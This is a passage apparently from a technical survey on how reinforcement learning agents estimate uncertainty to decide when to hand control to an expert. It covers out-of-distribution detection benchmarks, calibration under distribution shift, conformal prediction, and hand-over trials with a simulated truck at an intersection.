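A score can also be good enough for exploration but not for deferral, because an exploring agent compares only the actions available in one state. Suppose two actions have equal estimated values, and their uncertainty bonuses are 5 and 6 in a familiar state but 1 and 2 in an unfamiliar one. The agent tries the second action in both states, which may be good exploration. If it instead asked for help whenever the uncertainty of its chosen action exceeded 4, it would ask in the familiar state and act alone in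 the unfamiliar one.

The scale of the score can also be badly wrong. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained their variance estimate with a loss of the form

$$\frac{(s'-\hat s')^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\hat\sigma^2 ,$$

which is smallest on average when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error divided by $\lambda$. In the grid world they set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the ideal output was ten times the actual noise variance. They replaced negative bonuses with zero, and the agent explored well. Jiang and colleagues likewise observe that even biased estimates of epistemic uncertainty help exploration.

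An exploring agent, unlike a deployed truck, can also recover from many of its mistakes. If a state's score is too high, the agent visits the state and collects data that may lower the score. If the score is too low, the agent may still reach the state through random actions or in a later episode.

Failure at exploration can be more informative than success. If a score stays high in front of a noisy TV after long training, using it to decide when to ask for help would probably cause needless requests wherever the agent's inputs are random.

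## Benchmarks for detecting changed environments

A deployed agent is more likely to encounter a drifting sensor or a weak motor than states made of pure noise. Benchmarks for detecting such faults run a trained agent in normal and altered versions of its environment and measure how well a detector's score distinguishes the two. The score can come from the agent's own networks, but most detectors use a separate model of the environment and could monitor an agent from any of the five families.

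### Uncertainty in the agent's own networks

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well an agent's own outputs reveal a changed environment. They trained a DQN on CartPole and Pong, and DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, on swinging up a pendulum. They then changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces by factors of up to ten or twenty, or corrupted the images in Pong, and kept only the altered versions in which the agent failed. That selection suits deferral, since an agent that copes with stronger gravity needs no help.

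The score was how much the outputs varied across an ensemble, across runs with dropout, or across runs with DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units. When the pole in CartPole was four times its usual length, the mean AUROC over five trials was 0.883 for the ensemble and 0.880 for DropConnect. On the pendulum, the ensemble's means were only about 0.60 and 0.57. Dropout reached 0.68 on a different alteration, so these figures don't show which method is better. In Pong, the ensemble's best AUROC was higher than DropConnect's on seven of the eleven corruptions used to test both.

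The results also varied widely between trials. With eight times normal gravity in CartPole, DropConnect's best trial scored 0.992 and its worst 0.693. Stronger faults were not always easier to detect. As the blur in Pong increased, the ensemble's best AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84.

### Errors in predicting what happens next

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained models to predict an agent's next observations. Their detection score is the average distance between the predicted and actual observations. They tested seven environments with eight faults, four in the sensors and four in the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. Each fault began at a random time. They avoided faults that made the agent crash at once, because the aim is to catch faults before a crash, which is trivial to detect.

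Averaged over four types of model, the AUROC ranged across environments from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The faults that were harder to detect also reduced the return more. In LunarLander, the average return fell from 214 to about 147 with sensor faults and to about 104 with changed dynamics.

Detecting slow faults requires predicting further ahead. If a sensor drifts by 0.01 per step, its reading differs from a one-step prediction by only 0.01, but from a twenty-step prediction by 0.2. But a twenty-step prediction can't reveal a fault until at least twenty steps after it begins. False alarms were a bigger problem. Depending on the environment and the type of fault, the detectors raised the alarm on 9% to 18% of normal steps, far too often for an expert who has to respond each time.

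Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) focused on severe changes to the environment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their detector, PEDM, is an ensemble of networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next state. It outperformed earlier detectors on almost all of their new tests with changed dynamics.

PEDM can miss faults that are only visible over several steps. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes similar errors in every image. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) imitated such faults with noise that depends on its own earlier values. They trained agents with noise that was independent at each step, then introduced the dependence partway through an episode without changing the noise level. PEDM's AUROC averaged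 0.59 when this noise affected the agent's observations. One reason is that if a sensor reads 1 too high on every step, the change between readings still looks normal.

Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics such as peaks and autocorrelations over the last ten steps. It had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 tests with dependent noise. On faults like those Haider and colleagues used, DEXTER beat PEDM in nine of ten mild cases but lost to it in nine of ten severe ones.

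### Eight detectors on one lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on the same agent, a DQN that has learned to land a spacecraft in LunarLander. Each detector learned what is normal from 30 ordinary landings. The benchmark then introduced nine faults, with 20 episodes for each. Every fault began at step 166 of 500.

The table gives the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raised an alarm at its actual threshold, with runs that never raised one counted as 334 steps.

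| Detector | What raises the score | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | The next state is far from every prediction | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Recent steps have unusual statistics | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Density estimate | Normal data contain few similar cases | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Models predict different next states | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
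| Autoencoder | A network reconstructs the input badly | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The input is far from the normal average | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches of flight separate quickly | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations add up | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

PEDM and ensemble disagreement both use several models of the environment, but they measure different things. Let $\hat s^{(m,k)}$ be the $k$-th random prediction of the next state from model $m$, let $\hat s^{(m)}$ be the single prediction of model $m$ in the disagreement detector, and let $\bar s$ be the average of those single predictions. The scores are

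$$\underbrace{\min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}\big\rVert^2}_{\text{PEDM}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\big\lVert \hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\big\rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

Suppose three models predict that firing the engine will bring the lander to a speed of 1.9, 2.0 or 2.1. A fault makes the engine stronger, and the speed reaches 3.5. The disagreement between the models is only 0.007, because it does not depend on the actual speed, while the PEDM score is $(3.5-2.1)^2 = 1.96$. Disagreement therefore reflects a change in the dynamics only once the change takes the lander into states where the models differ. But the agent can compute disagreement before acting, whereas PEDM, like the temporal-difference error, requires the next state.

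Taking the minimum should also help PEDM ignore ordinary randomness. If a familiar action has random results, the models learn to spread their predictions, and one prediction will usually be close to what happens. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its simulated landings are deterministic.

The benchmark also doesn't rank the five families of methods. The disagreement in the table is between models that predict the next state, not between value networks, and no detector uses the DQN's Q-values. The AUROC of 0.720 therefore doesn't indicate how well a bootstrapped DQN, for example, would recognise the same faults. Results for states made up of eight numbers may not carry over to camera images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines limits of ensemble uncertainty in models that compress images into a learned internal state.

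### Which faults are hard to detect

No detector was best for every fault:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in all sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensors randomly reading zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0 |
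| Readings arriving late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine repeating one action | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The first five faults are edits to recordings of normal landings, so the agent never reacted to them. The results show whether a detector can recognise a corrupted recording, but not whether the agent would have needed help. Late readings are hard to recognise because each one is a normal state from an earlier moment.

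The other four faults acted during the flight. The low AUROC for the main-engine fault may be partly due to the benchmark's labels, which count every step after the fault begins as faulty, even when the main engine is off. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and guessed on the rest would score only $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

The size of a fault also affects detection. When the simulator multiplied every movement by 1.15, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608. It reached 0.927 only when the factor was 2.2.

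### Comparing scores at the same moment

A detector's score can change during a normal landing, for example because the craft slows down and touches the ground. Suppose the scores on four steps of every landing are 1, 2, 3 and 4, whether or not a fault occurs after the second step. Comparing the scores before and after a fault then gives an AUROC of 1, even though the scores do not respond to the fault.

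*OOD-RL-Bench* avoids this by comparing faulty steps with the same steps of a normal landing that had the same random seed. In the example, scores of 3 and 4 are compared with scores of 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 0.5. This correction reduced the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, and that of PEDM from 0.935 to 0.874. As a further check, the benchmark labelled the later part of normal landings as faulty. Lyapunov divergence still reached an AUROC of 0.812, although these landings had no faults.

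The earlier results of Danesh and Fern and of Nasvytis and colleagues rely on comparing steps before and after a fault in the same episode. The faulty steps therefore always come later than the normal ones, and starting the fault at a random moment doesn't fix this problem.

### Good ranking, late alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC but the longest delay, at 272 of 334 steps. It never raised a timely alarm for the main-engine fault. The cause was its alarm threshold, set at the highest score in a separate set of normal data. If nearly all normal scores are below 3 but one is 20, a score of 5 during a fault ranks above almost every normal score without triggering an alarm.

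Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores as their threshold, which makes them faster but allows more false alarms, so the delays are not a fair comparison of speed. If 1% of normal steps exceed a threshold, even a score made of independent random numbers will trigger an alarm within 100 steps on average, sooner than seven of the eight detectors. The cumulative sum detected the main-engine fault fastest, with a delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

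When every movement was enlarged, time-series features offered a better compromise between AUROC and delay. Their AUROC was 0.899, close to PEDM's 0.927, and their delay was 27 steps instead of 297.

Detection can still be slow when evidence is added up over time. Nasvytis and colleagues combined PEDM with a cumulative sum and chose a threshold that should cause a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. With severe faults in CartPole, the alarm came within three steps on average. On a simulated robot arm with a severe action-scaling fault, PEDM's AUROC was 0.95, but the alarm took 197 steps in an episode of about 200.

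### A guaranteed detection rate

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, choose the alarm threshold to guarantee a detection rate. They train five networks to reconstruct the next state, given the current one, and expect large errors on transitions that were rare in training. They set the threshold at the $\delta$ quantile of the errors on a set of normal transitions. The detector raises an alarm if all five networks' errors reach the threshold. They state that this guarantees detection of a share $1-\delta$ of unfamiliar transitions.

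With 1,000 normal errors and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 50th smallest error. A single network would catch at least 95% of faulty transitions if the errors on those transitions tend to be no smaller than normal ones. The calibration data contain no faults, so they can't be used to check this assumption. About 95% of normal transitions would also exceed the threshold, so this detection rate is no better than a useless score would achieve.

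Requiring all five networks to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms but also weakens the guarantee. If their errors were independent, both rates would fall to $0.95^5$, or 77%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. An expert would also need a limit on false alarms.

The method did well on AUROC, which doesn't depend on this threshold. Prashant and colleagues compared the method with several detectors, including UBOOD, which uses dropout to estimate the agent's epistemic uncertainty. They tested unfamiliar states in the normal environment separately from changes to physical properties such as gravity.

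| Environment | Unfamiliar states: transitions | Unfamiliar states: UBOOD | Changed physics: transitions | Changed physics: UBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.583 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.696 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.669 |

The agent's own uncertainty was nearly as good at recognising unfamiliar states but clearly worse with changed physics. Changed physics affects such a score only once it leads the agent into unfamiliar states, as with the disturbed actions in Charpentier and colleagues' tests.

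However, the test of unfamiliar states does not distinguish an agent's lack of experience from randomness in the outcomes. Prashant and colleagues deliberately count states with highly random outcomes as out-of-distribution, and their unfamiliar examples were both rare and random. A detector using this definition could flag the truck's hidden car even if the truck had encountered many hidden cars before.

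### Critics trained to disagree

Domain randomisation is a way of preparing an agent for the real world by varying the simulator's properties, such as mass or friction, during training. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* uses the varied data to train an ensemble of critics to disagree. Its method, UARL, trains each critic normally on data from the ordinary simulator. On data from an altered simulator, it adds the penalty

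$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\right),$$

where $y_i$ is critic $i$'s own temporal-difference target and $\delta$ is now a distance, set to 0.01. The penalty is 1 if the critic matches its target, 0.61 if it is 0.01 away, and almost zero if it is 0.05 away. Critics therefore gain by being slightly wrong on the altered data. But the penalty moves each critic away from its own target, not away from the other critics. Two critics with the same target could both end up 0.05 too high and still agree.

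UARL checks whether a policy is ready for deployment by computing the critics' variance on data recorded where the agent will work. If the variance is too high, UARL widens the range of simulated conditions, continues training and checks again.

In tests on a simulated four-legged robot whose mass varied, UARL consistently separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions as the familiar range grew. Four other methods with several critics did so inconsistently or not at all. EDAC, which also trains critics to differ, separated them well after one round of further training but rarely after the second. These tests varied the same property that UARL had used to make its critics disagree, so they don't show whether the critics would also disagree about a kind of change that the altered simulator didn't include.

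The researchers also tried the method on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot, using recordings of ten walks by a safe default policy. UARL rejected a policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body because its variance was too high. Training with changes of up to 3 kg brought the variance below the threshold, and the new policy completed every 60-second trial on three kinds of floor, including with a 3 kg load. Its success doesn't establish that the rejected policy would have failed. The method also depends on recordings that represent the conditions of use, so it suits a developer who already has a safe policy to collect them better than one whose agent first encounters a fast car on the road.

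## Calibration and how it fails under distribution shift

A fixed threshold works only if the score keeps a stable relation to the agent's actual errors, and calibration tests that relation. If an agent predicts a return of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and its errors follow a bell curve, the actual return should fall between 41.8 and 58.2 about 90% of the time.

### Testing the intervals of a Q-value

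To test a Q-value, a developer puts the agent in a state, forces the action, lets the policy run to the end of the episode and adds up the discounted rewards. After many repeats, the developer checks how often the agent's intervals contained the result. If they contained it too rarely, the agent is overconfident.

The right comparison depends on what the interval describes. In state A from the first section, where the return is 1 or 9, a well-trained ensemble might predict 5 with a variance of 0.01. Its 90% interval, roughly 4.8 to 5.2, contains the mean return but neither possible return. Checking an epistemic interval therefore requires averaging many returns. Even with 100 returns from state A, the average has a standard error of 0.4.

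In supervised learning, the labels don't depend on the model, but a value network's training targets contain its own estimates. This is why Diaz-Bone and colleagues call value estimation fundamentally harder than regression. The correct value also changes whenever the policy does, so returns measured before an update may no longer be correct labels afterward.

Even with a simulator, the measurement can go wrong. In Prasad's first audit of distributional agents, each restart also copied the simulator's random number generator, so every run replayed the same future and all the risk the networks predicted looked false. A later pilot used only 200 restarts per action, and its fixed threshold classified chance differences between samples from the same distribution as real risk in two thirds of the cases.

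### Asking a teacher for advice

Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, tested both calibration and usefulness. During training, a DQN could ask a teacher, another DQN that had already learned the task, which action to take. The student asked when the variance of its Q-values, averaged over all actions, exceeded a fixed threshold, up to 2,000 times.

Two of the three estimators were a bootstrapped ensemble and dropout. The third was a variance network, a single network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each action. Besides the usual squared error, its training minimises

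$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the temporal-difference target. On average, this is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared difference between target and prediction. The network therefore learns to predict its own squared temporal-difference error, and the prediction is available before the agent acts.

The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over 15 training runs. Higher is better.

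| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network | Baseline DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 | 1,166 |
| Acrobot | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 | −15,176 |
| Mountain Car | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 | −11,712 |
| LunarLander | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 | 1,135 |

The variance network's lead was statistically significant on CartPole and Acrobot. It scored about the same as the ensemble on LunarLander and on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Whether it made fewer requests than the ensemble also depended on the task. It made 409 requests in the first 100 episodes of CartPole, compared with 1,653 for the ensemble and 2,000 for dropout. But on Mountain Car it used its whole request budget within 150 episodes, when the ensemble had made only 174 requests.

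To test calibration, Nuttall ran each trained policy 100 times from the start state and compared the returns with the estimators' intervals. None of the three estimators was well calibrated, and most of their intervals were too narrow. The variance network underestimated the uncertainty on every task except CartPole. On LunarLander, its calibration error, a sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual frequencies, was 5.66, while the ensemble's was 1.11. Since the two earned similar rewards there, Nuttall suggests that calibration may matter less for seeking advice. But the test covered only one state and one action per task, with no distribution shift, so it provides little evidence about the states where an agent would most need to ask for help.

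A simpler test with 2,000 noisy points along a line gave the opposite ranking. Calibration error was 0.003 for the variance network, 2.71 for dropout and 5.35 for the ensemble. The test put dropout and the ensemble at a disadvantage because they estimate uncertainty about the line, not the scatter of points around it.

### When a noise-sensitive score wins

Nuttall treats the variance network as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but CartPole and Acrobot, where it performed best, have no random outcomes. The variance it learned there must have come from inaccurate predictions and shifting targets, which are signs that the agent still has something to learn. Its success therefore doesn't show that agents should ask for help when outcomes are random. In a noisy environment, the score would also include the noise, so the truck would keep asking about the hidden car however often it had practised.

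Timing may also explain part of the result. By episode 30 of CartPole, the variance network had made 262 requests and the ensemble one, because the ensemble's scores were still below the threshold of 0.3 that all three methods shared. Nuttall did not include an agent that asked at random moments at the same rate, which would have shown how much the choice of states mattered.

A second experiment replaced the fixed threshold with a relative one. The agent asked for help when its current score was higher than a certain share of its recent scores. The share started at 75%, rose after good episodes and fell after bad ones. The variance network then had the highest total on all four tasks, although its lead on Mountain Car was within the margin of error. Its advantage was therefore probably not just due to its scale happening to suit the fixed thresholds.

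Advice during training also has a different purpose from deferral after deployment. A teacher's answer is useful if it speeds up learning, even in a state where a mistake would do no harm. Paplhám and colleagues conclude from their rankings that researchers must specify the decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. A score that works well for choosing when to ask a teacher must still be tested on whether it helps prevent collisions.

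### Recalibration on familiar data

If a model's 90% intervals contain only 60% of the measured values, the developer can widen them all until they contain 90%. This works as long as the model's errors after deployment resemble its errors on the calibration data.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how methods for estimating uncertainty cope with distribution shift, using classifiers. It found that recalibration after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

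Recalibrating newer classifiers can worsen their calibration under distribution shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that recent image models are underconfident on familiar photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, had an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Corrupting the images lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident becomes better calibrated as the corruption gets worse. Recalibration removes the underconfidence that offsets this drop in accuracy. On the two most severe levels of corruption, the gap for a model called EVA was 0.018 and 0.034 larger with temperature scaling than without it.

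Suppose a model is 80% confident and 90% accurate on familiar images. Recalibration raises its confidence to 90%. If a distribution shift then lowers accuracy to 75% without changing confidence, the original model is overconfident by 5 points and the recalibrated one by 15.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) were the best calibrated, especially when each member was recalibrated before averaging. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method with smaller calibration gaps than most competing methods at every level of corruption on two small-image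 datasets.

There is less evidence on value estimates. In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a DQN with confidence bounds became overconfident when CartPole changed, because it could not detect the change. A version that also estimated how common the current data were stayed well calibrated. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles a change in rewards by fitting its correction to a small batch of data from the new conditions, which a truck would not have when it first encounters a fast car.

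Recalibration also can't supply information that a score lacks. When Prasad rescaled the predicted differences in risk to match actual returns in the simplified Atari games, the only correction that reduced the false predictions shrank the largest ones to between 12% and 22% of their original size. The networks then passed the test because they predicted almost no difference in risk, and they no longer identified any real difference.

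A threshold chosen on familiar data can also be too high, as the slow alarms in *OOD-RL-Bench* showed.

### Scores without a stable scale

Nuttall's fixed thresholds ranged from 0.05 on Acrobot to 16 on LunarLander. The scale of the uncertainty scores also changed during training. On CartPole, the agent with dropout had used its whole budget by episode 30, yet its average uncertainty score kept rising even after it had mastered the task. Prasad's largest predicted differences in risk grew during training in all 15 runs. Ensemble disagreement can also shrink as networks get wider. Developers therefore need to choose the threshold again after changing the method, the network or the amount of training.

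A relative threshold avoids this problem, and it reduced dropout's requests on CartPole by a third. But if the scores in a stretch of driving all come from the same distribution, the current score exceeds 75% of recent ones about a quarter of the time. The truck would therefore ask for help on about a quarter of its decisions on a familiar road. It would ask no more often on a road full of fast cars once high scores had become the norm there.

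### Changes that the features hide

If the truck's encoder gives fast and slow cars the same features, their uncertainty is the same too, and recalibration can't separate them.

Sometimes the right action changes but the input doesn't. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to copy an expert placing a cup, then had the expert start placing it in a different spot. The robot's states were still familiar, so nothing in the input would make an ensemble of three networks disagree, and only the expert's feedback could reveal the error. At the switch, the ensemble's intervals of three standard deviations missed up to 100% of the expert's actions, yet the expert was in control on only about 30% of steps.

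### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into an interval with a guarantee. The developer collects $n$ calibration cases, sorts the model's errors from smallest to largest, and takes the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the half-width of the interval, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest error.

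The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument holds for any model, though a poor model gets wide intervals.

This guarantee is an average over cases. If one crossing in ten involves a fast car, 90% intervals could contain every return with slow cars and none with fast ones. The basic method also gives every state the same width, so the width can't be used to trigger a request for help. Dividing each error by the ensemble's standard deviation before sorting fixes this. If the 90th smallest ratio is 3, each interval extends three standard deviations either way. But this still ranks states by uncertainty in the same order as the ensemble, so conformal prediction doesn't help if the ensemble's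 members agree on a wrong return for the fast car.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses such intervals to trigger a safety override. It puts them around the predicted path of a system under a learned controller, and the override takes over if any path inside them would break a specified rule. It widens the intervals to allow for moderate shifts, assuming that the new distribution stays within a known distance of the old one.

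### Why control breaks the guarantee

The steps of an episode are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the last. One solution is to treat each episode as a single case and use its largest error. The developer then needs 99 episodes instead of 99 steps.

Changing the policy is a bigger problem. A conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data, as *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains. Deferral itself changes the policy. Once an expert takes over in some states, the agent encounters a different mix of states, and its old errors may no longer be representative.

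Binny and Dixit (2025) measured this effect in *Who Moved My Distribution?* with simulated vehicles that predict each other's movements and plan around them. When a vehicle leaves a wider margin, the others react, which changes the prediction errors that determined the margin. The planners were not reinforcement learning agents, but they had the same problem.

With three vehicles and a target of at most 10% misses, intervals calibrated once missed 40.4% of positions. Recalibrating over four rounds reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor reduced it to 7.1%. With two vehicles, only one of which used the intervals, intervals calibrated once were instead too wide. They missed just 0.3% against a target of 15%, and the vehicle using them was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. It succeeded in 90.5% of trials, compared with about 97% after repeated recalibration.

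Binny and Dixit prove that the rounds converge if each change in the intervals leads to a smaller change in the next round. Changes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 die out, for example, while changes of 1, 1.2 and 1.44 keep growing. In the three-vehicle test, the version without retraining started to drift again when run past four rounds.

Another option is to add a margin to the threshold for each policy update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calculates this margin by multiplying the size of the update by a limit on how strongly the surroundings can react. If the old threshold is 2 metres, the limit is 3 and the policy changes by 0.1, the new threshold is 2.3 metres. The developer has to know the limit in advance.

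*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that using the intervals to choose a policy also voids the guarantee. A developer who picks the most ambitious policy that still looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk the data understate. The paper's method starts from a policy known to be safe and caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. The new policy can therefore never take an action that the safe one never takes. The method uses the safe policy's data to choose the cap.

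The method assumes that only the agent's behaviour changes, so its guarantee does not apply if, for example, faster cars appear on the road. The guarantee also covers only the average risk across deployments. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) warns that a particular deployment can still exceed the limit. An average risk of 5% could mean no failures in 19 deployments and constant failure in the twentieth.

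### Intervals that adapt online

Some methods drop exchangeability and adjust the interval as results come in. Quantile tracking changes the half-width $q$ after each step:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss widens the interval by 0.09 and a hit narrows it by 0.01, so the width settles when there is one miss for every nine hits.

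Over a long run, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ however the data change. If errors never exceed 1, the bound that Zhao and colleagues cite keeps that share within $11/T$ of $\alpha$ after $T$ steps in this example. That is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 11 after 100, so the bound gives short episodes little protection. The interval also widens only after a miss, and for the truck the first miss could be a collision.

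An older method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the target miss rate, which in turn changes the interval width. *CAS* (2026) applies it to a search agent whose policy keeps changing, with the same kind of long-run guarantee. A series of misses can make the intervals infinitely wide, and an agent that asked for help whenever they were too wide would then ask at every step.

Zhao and colleagues adapted quantile tracking to experts who only sometimes give feedback. Their method divides each adjustment by the probability of receiving feedback, so if the expert responds on one step in five, each adjustment is five times as large. The robot asks for help when its interval is too wide.

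When the simulated expert moved the cup's destination, the share of steps under the expert's control rose from about 20% to 60%, and the robot learned the new behaviour faster with this method than with the ensemble. At worst, 40% of the expert's actions fell outside the method's intervals. On a real robot arm that wiped a whiteboard, requests for help also increased after the expert switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. But when the robot's starting position changed and the expert's goal stayed the same, the method did about as well as the ensemble.

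These experiments also relied on help that the robot had not requested. The expert stepped in at random on about 20% of steps, and this feedback exposed the first errors. Without it, a robot whose interval is below the threshold never asks, so it receives no feedback and its interval never changes.

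## Trials in which the agent hands over control

AUROC and calibration evaluate a score on its own. In a hand-over trial, an expert takes control when the score crosses a threshold, and researchers measure the outcome, such as the number of collisions or the return after subtracting a penalty for help. The outcome also depends on the expert's ability and on how the developer chose the threshold.

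### A truck that stops when its networks disagree

Hoel and colleagues ran such a trial at the intersection from the first section. They trained four agents in dense traffic: a DQN, the distributional agent IQN, an ensemble of ten value networks with random prior functions, and Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN), which combines the last two. Each agent trained for three million steps with each of five random seeds, then drove 1,000 new episodes. The simulated cars never braked for the truck, so collisions were more common than in ordinary traffic.

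The EQN agent hands control to a backup program if the standard deviation of the averaged quantiles exceeds a threshold $\sigma_a$, or if the standard deviation between the networks' mean returns exceeds a threshold $\sigma_e$. The backup program then stops the truck or, if it is too late to stop before the intersection, carries out the agent's chosen action.

The table gives results in familiar traffic, where no car wants to drive faster than 15 m/s.

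| Agent | Hand-over threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN | None | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN | $\sigma_a = 2$ | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| IQN | $\sigma_a = 1$ | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Ensemble with random priors | None | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | $\sigma_a = 1.5$ | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | $\sigma_a = 1$ | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | $\sigma_a = 1.5$ and $\sigma_e = 1$ | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

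The aleatoric trigger alone can eliminate collisions, but only by making the truck very slow. In one episode, a car had slowed down behind another that was turning off. The IQN agent chose "go", as if the slowing car would turn too, although the variance of its predicted returns was 12. A threshold of $\sigma_a = 3$ (a variance of 9) would have stopped the truck, but a threshold of 4 (a variance of 16) would not have.

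An alternative is to train the agent to avoid risk. An IQN agent that maximised the average of its worst tenth of returns also collided in 0.2% of episodes, but took 45.0 seconds to cross, compared with 39.2 for the agent with a threshold. A developer can change a threshold after training, while each level of risk aversion requires a new training run. But the threshold needs a safe backup, which many tasks don't have.

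Adding the epistemic trigger removed EQN's remaining collisions but added 1.7 seconds, about the same as the variation between runs. Hoel and colleagues suspect that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them still differ.

### Faster cars

In the test with faster cars, Hoel and colleagues started the truck close to the intersection, with a clear view, to rule out chance. Without a threshold, collisions increased significantly as the maximum speed rose from 15 to 25 m/s. With a strict enough threshold on disagreement, the ensemble with random priors had almost no collisions at any speed, and EQN behaved similarly. In the episode from the first section, the truck with a threshold stopped for the car approaching at 23 m/s.

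Handing over control also led to more timeouts, episodes in which the truck has not crossed after 100 seconds. The backup program is no better at judging fast cars than the agent, so it can only wait. Suppose that without a threshold, the truck crossed in 80% of episodes and collided in 20%. With rewards of 10 for crossing and −10 for colliding, and ignoring discounting, it would average 6, while a truck that always waited would average 0. Waiting is still the right choice if a real collision is much worse than the reward reflects, but an expert who could judge fast cars would also prevent many of the timeouts.

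A truck that always stopped would also have no collisions, so showing that disagreement picks the right moments to stop would require a comparison with a truck that stops equally often at random. Hoel and colleagues did not report one. They did vary the ensemble and show that the size of the effect depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. With a fixed threshold of $\sigma_e = 2$, ensembles with too few networks or too weak a prior did not disagree enough about fast cars to prevent the collisions.

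Those settings mattered less in familiar traffic:

| Prior scale | Networks | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.0% | 29.4 s |
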